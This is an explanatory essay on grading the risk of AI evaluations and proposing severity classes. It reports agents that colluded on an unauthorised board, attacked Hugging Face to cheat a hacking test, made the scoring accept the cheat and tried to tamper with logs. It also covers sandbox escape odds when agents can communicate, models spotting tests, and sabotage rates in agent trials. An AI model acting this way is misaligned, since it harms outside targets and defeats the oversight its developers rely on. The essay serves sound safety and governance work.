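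According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days to get past a common test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents took less than four hours to develop a general way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

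OpenAI could have graded the test beforehand like any other use. The plausible accident was an attack on an outside organisation, and its severity would have depended on the target. An attack on a hospital, for example, could kill people. The agents acted without anyone approving each step or monitoring the model that escaped, which is close to EASA's Level 3B. A developer would hesitate to sell a product with those grades, whatever its capability tier.

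A hazard analysis would also have covered whether the sandboxes were independent. If each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents can communicate, the one that succeeds can tell the rest. Separating the sandboxes then adds no protection, just as a second neural network adds none if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

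The UK government's testers have since introduced something like a graded scheme. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident with Mythos 5. The institute tightened control over internet access, began to monitor tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them, then resumed most of its testing at the start of October. It had given agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. Removing that access makes a test safer but less realistic, and a model may recognise a less realistic test more easily.

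UK AISI has also tested models as internal research agents, the role that most needs a high grade. It found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while the later Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the tendency. The institute cautions that it tried only a limited number of scenarios and that models may recognise the tests. Still, such a difference could affect how much authority a company gives each model, and it would not show up in a capability tier.

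Someone also has to check the grades developers give their own tests, which outsiders rarely see. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's review of the July incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If OpenAI had recorded a severity class and an AI level before the test, the reviewers could have compared those grades with what happened, as accident investigators did with Boeing's classification of MCAS.
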